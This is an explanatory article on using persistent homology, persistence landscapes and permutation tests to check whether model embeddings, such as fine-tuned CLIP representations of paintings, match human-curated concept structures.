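# Testing whether a model's representations preserve human-defined concept structure, using topological summaries

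## Embeddings, concept structure and persistent homology

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers work as coordinates, so each input becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. One much-studied version of CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI developed in 2021, uses 768 numbers per picture. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to be close together. For example, a photograph of a cat is usually closer to a photograph of a dog than to one of a truck. The embeddings of a chosen set of items, together with the distances between them, make up the model-extracted space.

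Testing whether a model preserves human-defined concept structure means comparing its representations with people's own accounts of how the concepts relate. These seldom come in the same form. The model's representations are a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions, while the human account may be a sketch or a classification scheme. Topological data analysis, the branch of applied mathematics that studies the shape of data, makes the two comparable by summarising each through its distances alone. Its main tool, persistent homology, tracks how points join into groups and loops as the scale grows. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, date the field's real start to papers of 2002 and 2005 on persistent homology. Researchers have since applied topological data analysis widely to neural networks, most often to their internal representations, according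 to a survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*.

### Why look inside a model

Developers normally judge a model by its score on test examples left out of training, but these scores don't help them choose between models that all do well. In *Persistent Convolution*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) adapted CLIP to tell apart paintings by Turner, Serebriakova and Chagall, producing seven versions that differed in how much the new training changed the original model. All seven scored between 96.88 and 100 percent on the test set. The highest and lowest scores differ by only one or two paintings, too few to justify choosing one version over another.

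Test sets also cover only a small fraction of the inputs a model will meet in use. Ashoff and Rodu cite a RAND Corporation estimate that existing fleets of self-driving cars would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. Embeddings offer a different kind of evidence because they show how a model arranges its inputs, as well as which answer it gives. The coverage problem remains, since someone still has to choose the items to embed. Ashoff and Rodu present their tests as a supplement to test scores. They expect the largest benefit for small models in fields where data are scarce. These models lack the large number of users who catch errors in big models.

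### Three ways to state how concepts relate

The simplest way to state a structure is to draw it. For the paintings, Ashoff and Rodu placed dots on a plane in three separate clumps, one per artist. They also used a coded arrangement that gives each painting its own axis, at right angles to all the others. All the paintings are then the same distance apart, so the arrangement contains no groups and can represent the absence of structure.

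An ontology is a formal account of the concepts in a domain and their relations, such as "a cat is an animal". It supplies links but no distances, so its users have to choose how to compute distances from the links. A common choice is to count the links on the shortest path between two concepts. Suppose cat and dog both link to animal, car and truck both link to vehicle, and animal and vehicle both link to thing. Then cat and dog are two links apart, and cat and truck are four links apart. Ashoff and Rodu think ontologies are especially useful in law and policy, where strict hierarchies of rules already exist.

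Researchers can also ask volunteers to rate how similar two things are, or to pick the odd one out of three, and convert the answers into a table of dissimilarities. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates such a table with the distances between a model's representations. The volunteers' answers record how a sample of people judge the concepts, whereas a drawing or an ontology records how its author thinks the concepts should relate.

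A curated baseline is any such set of points, distances or links that people have chosen as the standard of comparison. They also decide how many of its items should be archetypes, or clear examples of a concept, and how many should be borderline cases. That decision affects the results more than one might expect, as a small example will show.

### Local, global and alignment questions

A model might represent each concept as a single number, so that its embedding space is a line. In this example, cat is at 0, dog at 1, car at 5 and truck at 6.5.

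The local question is whether the examples of each concept lie close together. Here they do, since the two animals are 1 apart and the two vehicles are 1.5 apart. The global question is how the concepts lie relative to one another. Animals and vehicles are well separated, with a gap of 4 between their nearest members, dog and car. The alignment question is whether this space matches some other space. It matches the small ontology above in grouping but not in proportions, since the ontology puts both pairs at distance 2 and every animal at distance 4 from every vehicle.

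"Alignment" here means agreement between two spaces. In AI safety, the word more often means that a system does what its developers or users intend, which agreement between spaces does not imply. The meaning of "local" also varies between papers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defines local structure as the set of each item's nearest neighbours, and global structure as the set of links that connects all the items.

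### From distances to a growing network

Persistent homology starts from a table of distances. For the four items it looks like this:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| car | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| truck | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Chazal and Michel warn that the choice of distance may be critical, as the example shows. Many users of text embeddings measure the angle between two points as seen from the origin. By that measure, dog, car and truck would be at distance zero from each other because all three lie in the same direction from 0, so the analysis could not detect the gap between animals and vehicles.

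The next step is to link every pair of items whose distance is at most a threshold t. Three mutually linked items form a filled triangle, four form a solid tetrahedron, and so on. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t, which contains a set of items σ exactly when d(x, y) ≤ t for all x and y in σ. As t rises from zero, the complex gains links and triangles and never loses any. This growing sequence of complexes is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

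An alternative construction, the Čech complex, fills a triangle only when balls around its three corners share a common point. It has a stronger theoretical justification because, for points in ordinary space, it has the same topological features as the union of the balls, as Chazal and Michel explain. But the Vietoris–Rips complex requires only pairwise checks and so takes less computation, as *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) points out. More fundamentally, it suits concept comparisons because a table of similarity ratings comes with no surrounding space in which balls could overlap.

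Some authors measure scale by radius and others by distance. Ashoff and Rodu describe a ball growing around every point, with two points linked when their balls touch, so cat and dog, which are 1 apart, join at radius 0.5. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) also uses radii and doubles them to recover link lengths. All the numbers below are distances.

### Birth, death and the persistence diagram

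Homology counts the features of a complex at one fixed scale. H0 counts connected groups, H1 counts unfilled loops, and H2 counts voids. In general, H_p is the quotient Z_p / B_p. For loops, Z_1 contains all closed circuits of links, and B_1 contains those that bound filled triangles. Dividing by B_1 discards the filled circuits and treats two circuits as one loop if they differ only by filled triangles.

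Persistent homology tracks these features through the whole filtration. A feature's birth is the scale at which it first appears. A loop's death is the scale at which triangles have filled it in, and a group's death is the scale at which it merges into another group. When two groups merge, the older survives and the younger dies, a convention called the elder rule. In H0 every item starts as its own group at scale 0, so merging groups are always the same age, and either choice of survivor gives the same birth and death scales.

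For the four items the filtration runs as follows:

| Scale t | New link | Groups left | H0 death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | none |
| 1 | cat–dog | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | car–truck | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | dog–car | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | cat–car | 1 | none |
| 5.5 | dog–truck | 1 | none |
| 6.5 | cat–truck | 1 | none |

The H0 deaths are 1, 1.5 and 4. The deaths at 1 and 1.5 reflect local coherence, since each pair of similar items joins at a small scale. The death at 4 reflects the gap between animals and vehicles. The remaining group, which contains every item, never dies, and analysts usually drop it. No loops form, because each of the last three links completes a triangle that fills immediately.

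A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. Features that vanish soon after they appear lie close to the diagonal, and long-lived ones lie well above it. H0 points all have birth 0, so they lie on the vertical axis, here at heights 1, 1.5 and 4. Diagrams are awkward to average, so researchers convert them into curves such as persistence landscapes and silhouettes for statistical work.

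Short-lived features in H0 can be evidence of concept structure. The deaths at 1 and 1.5 are the evidence that cats group with dogs and cars with trucks, and an analyst who discarded them as noise could address only the global question. The textbook advice to read long-lived features as real and short-lived ones as noise is therefore misleading for H0 here, though *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis* (2026) describes the practice as typical.

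A single borderline item can change the summary. Adding a toy dog on wheels at position 3, halfway between dog and car, changes the deaths to 1, 1.5, 2 and 2. The gap of 4 disappears because the new item splits it in two, even though the original four items haven't moved. Ashoff and Rodu raise a related concern that topological summaries may lose their power to tell models apart if developers generate synthetic data to fill the spaces between existing examples.

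### H0, the minimum spanning tree and clustering

The H0 deaths can also be described without topology, as they are exactly the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the items without forming a circuit, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length.

The reason follows from Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for finding the minimum tree. It goes through all possible links from shortest to longest and accepts a link only if its two ends are not yet connected. The accepted links are exactly the ones that cause an H0 death. You et al. prove this match by induction. After any number of links, the filtration and the partly built tree have the same connected groups, so the next link merges two groups either in both or in neither. With n items there are always n − 1 such links. When several distances tie, there may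 be more than one minimum tree. All of these trees have the same link lengths, but they may join different pairs of items.

*Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) gives the standard exchange argument for why the tree built in this way is the shortest. Any spanning tree must include a link between an animal and a vehicle. There are four such links, with lengths 4, 5, 5.5 and 6.5, and the shortest is dog–car. In a tree without dog–car, one of the longer links can be replaced with dog–car to give a shorter tree, so the shortest tree must contain dog–car. Its links are cat–dog, car–truck and dog–car, with a total length of 6.5.

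This also explains why H0 is relevant to the global question as well as to close neighbours. Linking each item only to its nearest neighbour splits the example into two disconnected halves, whereas the tree has to connect them. You et al. use nearly the same layout, two tight clusters on a line, to prove that for any fixed number of neighbours, there are point sets that a nearest-neighbour graph leaves in two pieces but the tree connects.

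Mémoli and Singhal (2019) prove in *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* that this procedure is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. In one of their examples, three points a, b and c have distances 0.4 (a to b), 0.6 (b to c) and 0.7 (a to c). Points a and b merge at 0.4 and c joins them at 0.6, so the distance of 0.7 has no effect. More generally, two items share a group once the scale is at least as large as every step on some path between them. Cat and truck are 6.5 apart, but they share a group from a scale of 4 onwards because the path between them through dog and car has no step longer than 4.

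So H0 on its own is a new name for single-linkage clustering, an older method. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) credits Gower and Ross with showing in 1969 that a minimum spanning tree is enough to recover the whole single-linkage hierarchy. Like single linkage, H0 therefore uses only a small fraction of the pairwise distances. You et al. compare models on 1,024 paired images and texts. A set of that size has 523,776 pairwise distances, of which the tree uses 1,023. The topological approach extends the analysis to loops and voids.

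### Loops and H1

Mémoli and Singhal give the smallest example of a loop. Four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and distance is measured along the sides, so opposite corners are 2 apart. At scale 1, all four sides appear, connecting the points into one group and enclosing an empty middle. At scale 2, the diagonals appear and every triangle is filled in, so the loop disappears. The H1 diagram therefore has a single point, with birth 1 and death 2.

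Ashoff and Rodu illustrate H1 with points scattered along three separate rings of different sizes. As the scale grows, neighbouring points on the smallest ring link up first and form a loop, which soon fills in. Loops form later on the two larger rings and last much longer, producing the two highest points in the diagram. A small accidental loop also forms in the space between the rings and disappears almost at once, leaving a point near the diagonal. The usual advice to treat such points as noise is correct here. In H0, many deaths occur early as points merge within their rings. After a gap, two of the rings join, and the third joins them later.

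Some concepts have a circular order. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reports work by Engels and colleagues in which features extracted from language models for the days of the week and the months of the year lay in a circle. H0 could not detect this, because seven days equally spaced around a ring produce the same six identical deaths as seven days at that spacing along a straight line. H1 separates the two because the ring has one loop and the line has none. For most category structures, such as animals against vehicles, there is no prior reason to expect loops, and Ashoff and Rodu rely on H0 for their main results.

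### Stability

Two slightly different photographs of the same cat give slightly different points in the embedding space. A summary of the points is useful only if such small differences don't change it much. Persistence diagrams meet this requirement because the stability theorem guarantees that small movements of the points change the diagram only slightly.

The precise statement needs two measures of difference. The bottleneck distance d_b between two diagrams pairs up their points so as to make the largest shift as small as possible, and it allows short-lived features to pair with the diagonal, which amounts to letting them vanish. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance d_GH between two spaces is half the worst mismatch in pairwise distances that remains under the best possible pairing of their items. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give the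 bound

d_b(diagram of X, diagram of Y) ≤ 2 · d_GH(X, Y)

for Vietoris–Rips diagrams. An earlier paper had proved it for finite sets, and they extend it to a much larger class of spaces. They add that the bound is tight, so no smaller constant than 2 would do. In practical terms, if no entry in the distance table changes by more than some amount ε, no point of the diagram needs to shift by more than ε in either coordinate. Move dog from 1 to 1.2 and the deaths go from 1, 1.5 and 4 to 1.2, 1.5 and 3.8.

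The guarantee is weaker than it may sound for spaces with many dimensions, because small errors add up. An error of 0.1 in each of 768 coordinates moves a point by about 2.8. Similar spaces must have similar diagrams, but different spaces can also share a diagram, as the seven days on a ring and on a line do in H0. The diagrams also depend on the scale of the distances. If two models' embeddings differ only in that one set is ten times as spread out, every death in its diagram is ten times as large, so anyone comparing two models must first bring their distances to a common scale.

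## Testing a model's space against a curated space by shape alone

A shape-only method compares a topological summary of the model-extracted space with one of the curated baseline, ignoring which point stands for which item. Ashoff and Rodu have turned this idea into a statistical test with four phases. They choose the items, obtain a curated and a model-extracted space for them, turn each space into curves, and test whether the two sets of curves differ by more than chance would explain. Each model gets a p-value and a score that is lower when the model's space is closer in shape to the baseline.

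### The case for comparing shapes

Persistent homology can compare spaces with unrelated coordinates because it uses only the distances within each space. For example, it can compare dots in a two-dimensional drawing with 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings, even though no natural rule converts one set of coordinates into the other. It can also compare two models with different architectures, or a model with an ontology once the ontology's links have been converted into distances.

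Spaces with the same number of coordinates can be just as hard to compare directly. Rotating or shifting a set of points leaves the distances between them unchanged, so two models can represent the same structure with completely different coordinates. *Comparing multiple latent space embeddings using topological analysis* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for statistical models of networks, which place each member of a network at a point so that closer members are more likely to be linked. The usual remedy, Procrustes analysis, rotates one set of points onto another, but it requires both sets to have the same number of points and someone to specify which points match. Topological summaries can be compared even when the sets differ in size and no one has matched their points.

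This also makes the baseline easy to produce, because whoever draws the three clumps for the three painters doesn't have to decide where any single painting belongs. Ashoff and Rodu see this flexibility as the main benefit of their method, since people without technical training can plot their preferences and redraw the plot when those preferences change. They contrast their method with earlier tools such as the Embedding Comparator, which shows users the inputs that two models treat differently. In their view, none of these tools formally tests a model's space against a human account of the concepts. They acknowledge a limitation of comparing only shape, which is that swapping two items in the space leaves the result unchanged.

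### Choosing the items and the baseline

In the first phase, Ashoff and Rodu pick archetypes that ought to be distinct, then collect clear examples of each along with examples that blur the boundaries. The proportion of clear to borderline examples can vary widely. Their art collection has 423 works, divided evenly among three painters with recognisable styles. Their other collection has 312 computer-drawn images in which a point morphs gradually into a line, then a triangle, a square, a pentagon, a circle and back into the point. Because they sampled evenly along this sequence, most of the images are borderline.

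The second phase produces the two spaces. For the art, the model-extracted space consists of CLIP embeddings. For the shapes, it comes from small image classifiers that they trained themselves, with 128 numbers per image. The curated space comes from a person, who draws it or writes it down as coordinates. They ask only that the relationships come from "some deliberative and auditable process". Their experiments use three kinds of baseline:

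| Baseline | What it represents | H0 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Separated clusters | Distinct concepts | Many short ones, plus one long one fewer than there are clusters |
| Ring | Concepts that shade into one another in a cycle | Short ones only |
| Equidistant items | No grouping | All the same |

The shapes have seven baselines. The first has six tight clusters, and each later one adds noise until the clusters blur into a ring. A developer who wants sharply separated classes would use the first baseline, and one who wants smooth transitions would use the last. Developers usually want a model to score far from the equidistant baseline, as a model that has learned to group its inputs should.

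Ashoff and Rodu normalise the spaces before summarising them, which removes differences in overall size. The choice of normalisation can affect the result. In the earlier example, the H0 deaths for cat, dog, car and truck are 1, 1.5 and 4 in the model's space and 2, 2 and 4 in the small ontology. Dividing by each space's largest distance gives 0.15, 0.23 and 0.62 for the model and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the ontology. Dividing by the largest death instead gives 0.25, 0.375 and 1 for the model and leaves the ontology's values at 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Both spaces contain the same groups, but their summaries differ under either rule, and the size of the difference depends on the rule.

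The choice of divisor matters even more for a ring. On an evenly spaced ring, all the H0 deaths are equal, as they are in the equidistant baseline. But with 312 items, the gap between neighbours on the ring is about 1 percent of its diameter, while every gap in the equidistant baseline equals the diameter. Dividing by the largest distance preserves this difference, whereas dividing by the largest death makes the two baselines identical in H0.

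### Persistence landscapes

The third phase turns each persistence diagram into curves. *Statistical topological data analysis using persistence landscapes* (Bubenik, 2012) introduced one such conversion because a set of diagrams may have no single average. Suppose one diagram has features (0, 12) and (4, 16), written as (birth, death), and another has (4, 12) and (0, 16). To average them, an analyst has to pair up their features, and the two possible pairings fit equally well. One gives (2, 12) and (2, 16), and the other gives (0, 14) and (4, 14). Curves have only one average, the mean of their heights at each point.

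The landscape starts by giving each feature a tent-shaped function:

Λ(t) = max(0, min(t − b, d − t))

The tent rises from zero at the birth b, peaks halfway between birth and death at a height of (d − b)/2, and returns to zero at the death d. Long-lived features therefore have tall, wide tents. Drawing all the tents on the same axes gives the landscape, a sequence of curves:

λ_k(t) = the k-th largest value among Λ_1(t), Λ_2(t), …

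The top curve, λ_1, follows the highest tent at each point, the second curve follows the second-highest, and so on. Chazal and Michel point out that different diagrams always have different landscapes, so the conversion loses no information as long as the analyst keeps all the curves.

In H0 all births are at 0, so every tent starts at the same point and rises along the same line. Deaths at 1, 1.5 and 4 give tents with peak heights of 0.5, 0.75 and 2, and the two smaller tents lie entirely under the largest. The top curve is therefore the tent for the death at 4, which shows only the last merge, between animals and vehicles, and not the earlier merges of cat with dog and car with truck.

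The full sequence of curves in such a landscape still holds every death, because the second curve is exactly the tent for 1.5 and the third is the tent for 1. Ashoff and Rodu call such landscapes uninformative, but that is true only of the top curve. Bubenik and Dłotko (2015) note in *A Persistence Landscapes Toolbox for Topological Statistics* that, in general, when all the features overlap in scale, there are as many non-zero curves as features. The lower curves can also be useful. In *Statistical Methods in Topological Data Analysis for Complex, High-Dimensional Data* (2016), two large H0 curves serve as evidence that the data contain two groups. The same reading works for the four items if the analyst keeps the group that never dies and cuts it off at the largest distance, 6.5. The curves then have heights of 3.25, 2, 0.75 and 0.5, and the first two stand out.

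### An extra rotation for H0

Ashoff and Rodu solve the problem of the hidden tents by rotating the persistence diagram further than usual. A tent has a centre m and a height h, which come from the birth and death by a rotation through an angle θ and a rescaling by a factor α:

m = α(b cos θ − d sin θ)

h = α(b sin θ + d cos θ)

The standard values are θ = −π/4 and α = √2/2, which give m = (b + d)/2 and h = (d − b)/2, as in the tents above. Ashoff and Rodu print the height as (b − d)/2, which is a misprint, since it would be negative for every feature and their own matrix gives (d − b)/2.

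For H0 they use θ = −3π/8. With b = 0 and the same α, a death at d has a tent centred at about 0.65d with a height of about 0.27d. It stretches from about 0.38d to 0.92d, so tents for different deaths no longer start at the same place:

| Death | Standard tent | Standard height | Rotated tent | Rotated height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 1.39 | 0.41 |
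| 4 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 1.53 to 3.70 | 1.08 |

The top curve now has three peaks, one for each merge. It drops to zero between 1.39 and 1.53, which marks the jump from merges within the groups to the merge between them. In general, every distinct death has its own peak on the top curve, because the tent for a larger death starts and ends later. Two tents do not overlap when one death is more than about 2.4 times the other. Equal deaths still share a peak, so an analyst needs the lower curves to count them.

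The rotation makes the curve slightly harder to read, because the horizontal axis no longer shows the scale at which groups merge. To recover a death, the reader has to divide the position of its peak by 0.65. Small errors in the distances remain harmless, since moving a death by ε changes the height of the curve by at most about 0.92ε at any point.

The rotation is essential if the test uses only the top curve. Ashoff and Rodu's distance between landscapes, however, sums the differences over all the curves, so even the standard landscape would capture every merge. The rotation would then change only how much weight each merge has.

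### Persistence silhouettes

The silhouette combines all the tents into a single curve by averaging them. Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Convergence of Persistence Landscapes and Silhouettes*, define it as

φ(t) = Σ w_j Λ_j(t) / Σ w_j, with weights w_j = |d_j − b_j|^q

The power q determines how much long-lived features dominate. Ashoff and Rodu set it to 1/2, so a feature that lasts four times as long gets twice the weight. For deaths at 1, 1.5 and 4, the weights are 1, 1.22 and 2, and the longest-lived feature has 47 percent of the total weight. With q = 2, it would have 83 percent.

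Ashoff and Rodu apply the extra rotation to H0 silhouettes too, but only for consistency, since averaging does not hide the smaller tents. In the example, the rotated silhouette blends the tents for the deaths at 1 and 1.5 into one low hump that peaks at 0.12, and it has a separate peak of 0.51 for the death at 4. The top landscape curve keeps the two small merges separate.

The silhouette is more sensitive than the landscape to the number of small features. If a developer adds synthetic images very similar to existing ones, the new points produce many short-lived features. Ashoff and Rodu expect the landscape to stay much the same, while the silhouette may shift because its average includes the extra features. They suggest that comparing the two curves could help developers judge how they sample their data.

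### Averaging over subsamples

A statistical test needs many landscapes, but a space gives only one, so Ashoff and Rodu repeatedly draw a random subsample of the items and compute a landscape and a silhouette for each subsample. The mean of these curves represents the space as a whole, and the test uses the individual curves. They also plot a 95 percent confidence band around each mean curve as a visual guide, but don't use it in the test.

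The four items show how subsampling changes the deaths. Leaving out truck gives deaths of 1 and 4, leaving out car gives 1 and 5.5, leaving out dog gives 1.5 and 5, and leaving out cat gives 1.5 and 4. The last death averages about 4.6, compared with 4 for the full set, because removing items widens the gaps between those that remain. The two spaces therefore need subsamples of the same size, or the one with the smaller subsamples will seem more spread out. In the equidistant baseline, all subsamples of a given size have the same deaths, so the landscapes don't vary.

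Chazal, Fasy and colleagues had proposed subsampling for a different reason. Computing a diagram for a very large data set can take too long. They proved that the average landscape approaches a fixed curve as the number of landscapes grows, but left open how far that curve is from the landscape of the full data set. They also treat subsamples as practically independent only when each is much smaller than the full set, a condition that is hard to meet with the art test set of about sixty paintings.

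### The energy statistic and the permutation test

The fourth phase compares the two collections of landscapes. Ashoff and Rodu take their statistic from You, Kim and colleagues, who adapted it from a general method for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. It needs a distance between any two landscapes:

δ(λ, λ′) = ( Σ_k ∫ (λ_k(t) − λ′_k(t))² dt )^(1/2)

If the first space has n₁ landscapes and the second has n₂, the energy statistic is

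T = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · (2A − W₁ − W₂)

where A is the average distance between a landscape from the first space and one from the second, and W₁ and W₂ are the average distances within each space. The within-space averages include the zero distance from each landscape to itself. T is large when landscapes from different spaces are much further apart than landscapes from the same space.

Suppose that each space has two landscapes. Landscapes from the same space are 1 apart, and landscapes from different spaces are 3 apart. Then A is 3, W₁ and W₂ are both 0.5, and the factor in front is 1, so T = 6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5. To test whether 5 is large, we pool the four landscapes and randomly divide them into two new pairs, which can be done in only three ways. The original division gives 5, and each of the other two gives 1. The p-value is therefore 1/3, even though the two spaces are clearly separate,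 because four landscapes allow so few divisions.

With ten landscapes per space there are 92,378 divisions, and analysts usually try a random selection of them. For B random shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic of at least T) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the original division, so p can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

The test for silhouettes works the same way, with φ in place of λ. In both cases the score is T itself. When each space has n landscapes, T has a leading factor of n/2, so doubling the number of subsamples roughly doubles T if the spaces really differ. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same number of subsamples.

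Ashoff and Rodu also report two other distances between the mean curves, Wasserstein for landscapes and Jensen–Shannon for silhouettes. These generally point in the same direction as T but separate the models less well when the models differ in less controlled ways.

Testing several models against one baseline raises the chance of a false alarm. Ashoff and Rodu use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position i, that satisfies

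p_i ≤ iα / (m · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

where α is now the chosen limit, such as 0.05. That result and all those before it count as significant. With eight models and a limit of 0.05, a lone significant result would need a p-value of at most 0.0023. If all eight models differed from the baseline, 0.018 would be enough for each. The procedure is strict because it allows for any dependence between the tests, and here the tests share both a baseline and a set of items.

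### Earlier landscape tests

Permutation tests have been used on landscapes since landscapes were introduced. Bubenik drew 1,000 noisy points from the surface of a doughnut and 1,000 from a sphere of equal area, ten times each, and compared the mean landscapes. The H0 landscapes differed significantly (p = 0.011), even though both surfaces are a single piece and their mean curves looked very similar. One curve was shifted slightly relative to the other, which Bubenik describes as a geometric difference rather than a topological one. This sensitivity to geometry is useful for comparing concepts, since the gap between animals and vehicles is also a matter of distance.

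The same sensitivity complicates the claim that the test can compare spaces of any dimension. For each dimension from 2 to 10, Bubenik and Dłotko drew 1,000 sets of 100 random points from a box and rescaled them so that the average distance between points was 1. They then tested every pair of dimensions with 10,000 shuffles, and in H0 no shuffle produced a larger difference than the observed one. Random points tend to be more nearly equidistant in higher dimensions, even after rescaling. A clump of dots in a drawing and a clump of 768-dimensional embeddings may therefore differ significantly even if they represent the same concept equally well. Rankings of models with the same number of dimensions are less affected, because every model has the same mismatch in dimension with the drawing.

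You, Kim and colleagues replaced the comparison of means with the energy statistic, which can also detect differences in spread. They applied it to surveys from South Korean schools to test whether a reform programme had changed how students' answers related to one another. The number of students per school ranged from 21 to 81, so students could not be matched across schools. Each school supplied one landscape. The test found a difference between reformed and regular middle schools, but none among elementary or high schools. Ashoff and Rodu's p-values are harder to interpret than these because their landscapes come from overlapping subsamples of one space.

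Landscape permutation tests are still used to compare groups of networks. *Statistical Analysis of Network Collections Using Persistent Homology and Functional Data Analysis* (2026) describes a version that computes a t-statistic at every point along the curves and uses the largest as the test statistic.

### PRESTO

The closest predecessor to Ashoff and Rodu's work on neural networks is PRESTO, which compares models with one another rather than with a curated baseline. Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, designed it to measure how much a model's embeddings change with choices such as the architecture, training settings or data. The analyst first embeds a data set, and may divide the distances by the approximate diameter of the space. The analyst then projects the embeddings down to a few dimensions, so that the topology takes much less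 computation. PRESTO computes persistence diagrams from the projected embeddings and converts them into landscapes. If the analyst uses several random projections, it averages their landscapes.

The PRESTO distance between two models is the sum of the distances between their H0 landscapes, their H1 landscapes, and so on up to a chosen order. Projection distorts the spaces, but Wayland and colleagues prove that if it changes no space's summary by more than ℓ, the distance between two models grows by at most 2ℓ.

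They tested PRESTO on six language models and on many variational autoencoders, networks that compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. They found no consistent relationship between PRESTO distances and three existing measures of similarity between representations, all of which need matched items. They take this as a sign that PRESTO captures something different, though the result alone doesn't show whether what it captures is more useful. In one family of autoencoders, models that performed about equally well had landscapes of very different sizes. PRESTO also let them halve the number of training configurations to search while keeping a structurally similar representative for each one they dropped.

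Wayland and colleagues leave open how to interpret some of the choices in their method. From preliminary experiments, they suspect that normalised embeddings bring out differences in topology, while unnormalised ones mainly reflect differences in geometry. They also think fixed projections suit comparisons between models, and random projections are better for studying variation within a single model.

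## What shape-only tests have found

The best-controlled evidence comes from two experiments on images in which Ashoff and Rodu varied one training setting at a time and recorded how the test scores changed. They later studied language models. Other researchers have compared the shapes of embedding spaces across human languages and across subject areas within one language model.

### Paintings by three artists

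Ashoff and Rodu fine-tuned CLIP to name the painter of a picture. They trained on 70 percent of their 423 paintings, used another 15 percent for validation and kept 64 for the final test. Their method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's original weights W₀ and adds a small trainable correction:

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

Here x is the layer's input and h is its output. B and A are thin matrices whose product has rank at most r. With r = 8, the correction to a 768-by-768 weight matrix has 12,288 numbers to train instead of 589,824. The ratio α/r sets the strength of the adaptation. Ashoff and Rodu tried seven strengths, doubling from 0.125 to 8, and kept the original model for comparison. They describe strengths below 1 as subtle, about 2 as standard and above 4 as strong.

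They embedded the 64 test paintings with each model and compared the results with two baselines. As the strength rose, the embedding space moved closer to the drawing of three clusters and further from the equidistant baseline. This is expected, because the training rewards a model for telling the three painters apart. The result mainly confirms that the test can detect structure that training has put there.

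Accuracy followed a different course:

| Strength | Test paintings given to the wrong artist, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.125 and 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5, 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 4 and 8 | 2 |

The strongest adaptations, which the trend suggests were closest to three clusters, made the most errors. The differences are too small to mean much, but the experiment gave no evidence that matching the clusters more closely makes a better classifier. The score therefore helps a developer choose between models only if the developer already wants clusters.

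The scores against both baselines followed a fairly smooth curve except at strength 0.5, where they departed from it sharply. The models at 0.5 and 1 both classified every test painting correctly, but the one at 0.5 had a less structured space. To check whether this was an accident of training, Ashoff and Rodu trained four more models, at strengths 0.375, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. The departure covered a range of strengths around 0.5, and all four new models had accuracies of 98.44 or 100 percent. Ashoff and Rodu leave the cause open, but suggest that models in this range settle into a different local minimum, a solution that classifies the paintings well but arranges them differently from the solution that stronger adaptations reach.

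The extra runs make a one-off accident less likely, but they used new strengths instead of repeating the old ones. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and some of them produced embeddings with visibly different geometries. Training ten models at strength 0.5 and ten at strength 1 would show whether the gap between the two strengths is larger than the spread within each.

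### Shapes that morph into one another

The second experiment used the 312 images of a point morphing through five other shapes and back. Ashoff and Rodu labeled each image with the nearest of the six archetype shapes, or with the earlier shape if the image was exactly halfway between two. They then trained five small networks to predict these labels, each with a different limit on how far the training images could be from an archetype. The first network used only images within 10 percent of a full morph on either side of an archetype, such as a triangle one-tenth of the way to a square. The limits for the others were 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, with 50 percent covering the whole sequence. Finally, they embedded all 312 images with each network.

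They compared the five spaces with the seven drawings, which ranged from tight clusters to a ring. The ranking of the networks reversed depending on the drawing. The 50 percent network matched the tight clusters best, the 10 percent network matched the ring best, and most of the networks matched the drawings in between about equally well. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings were consistent with these scores. The images formed smooth transitions in the 10 percent network's plot and tighter groups in the 50 percent network's plot, with borderline images scattered between the groups.

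Ashoff and Rodu present the experiment as another case in which accuracy can't guide the choice of model, since four networks scored 100 percent and the 50 percent network scored 96.83 percent. These scores are not comparable, because each network was tested on images from its own restricted range. The 10 percent network was tested on about a dozen nearly perfect shapes, while the 50 percent network was tested on 63 images, including some about halfway between two shapes, and got two wrong. Scoring all five networks on the same held-out images from the full sequence would be fairer, and might well separate them without topology. However, the topological test needs no labels for the images it embeds, which would help a developer with many images and few labels.

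The networks also differed in how much training they received. The 10 percent network had roughly 45 training images and the 50 percent network about 220. With 15 passes through the data in batches of 32, training updated the first network's weights about 30 times and the second's about 105 times. Ashoff and Rodu infer from the ring that the 10 percent network learned that the shapes form a smooth sequence. But neighbouring images in the sequence already look similar, so even a barely trained network would tend to place them close together. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the ring existed before training.

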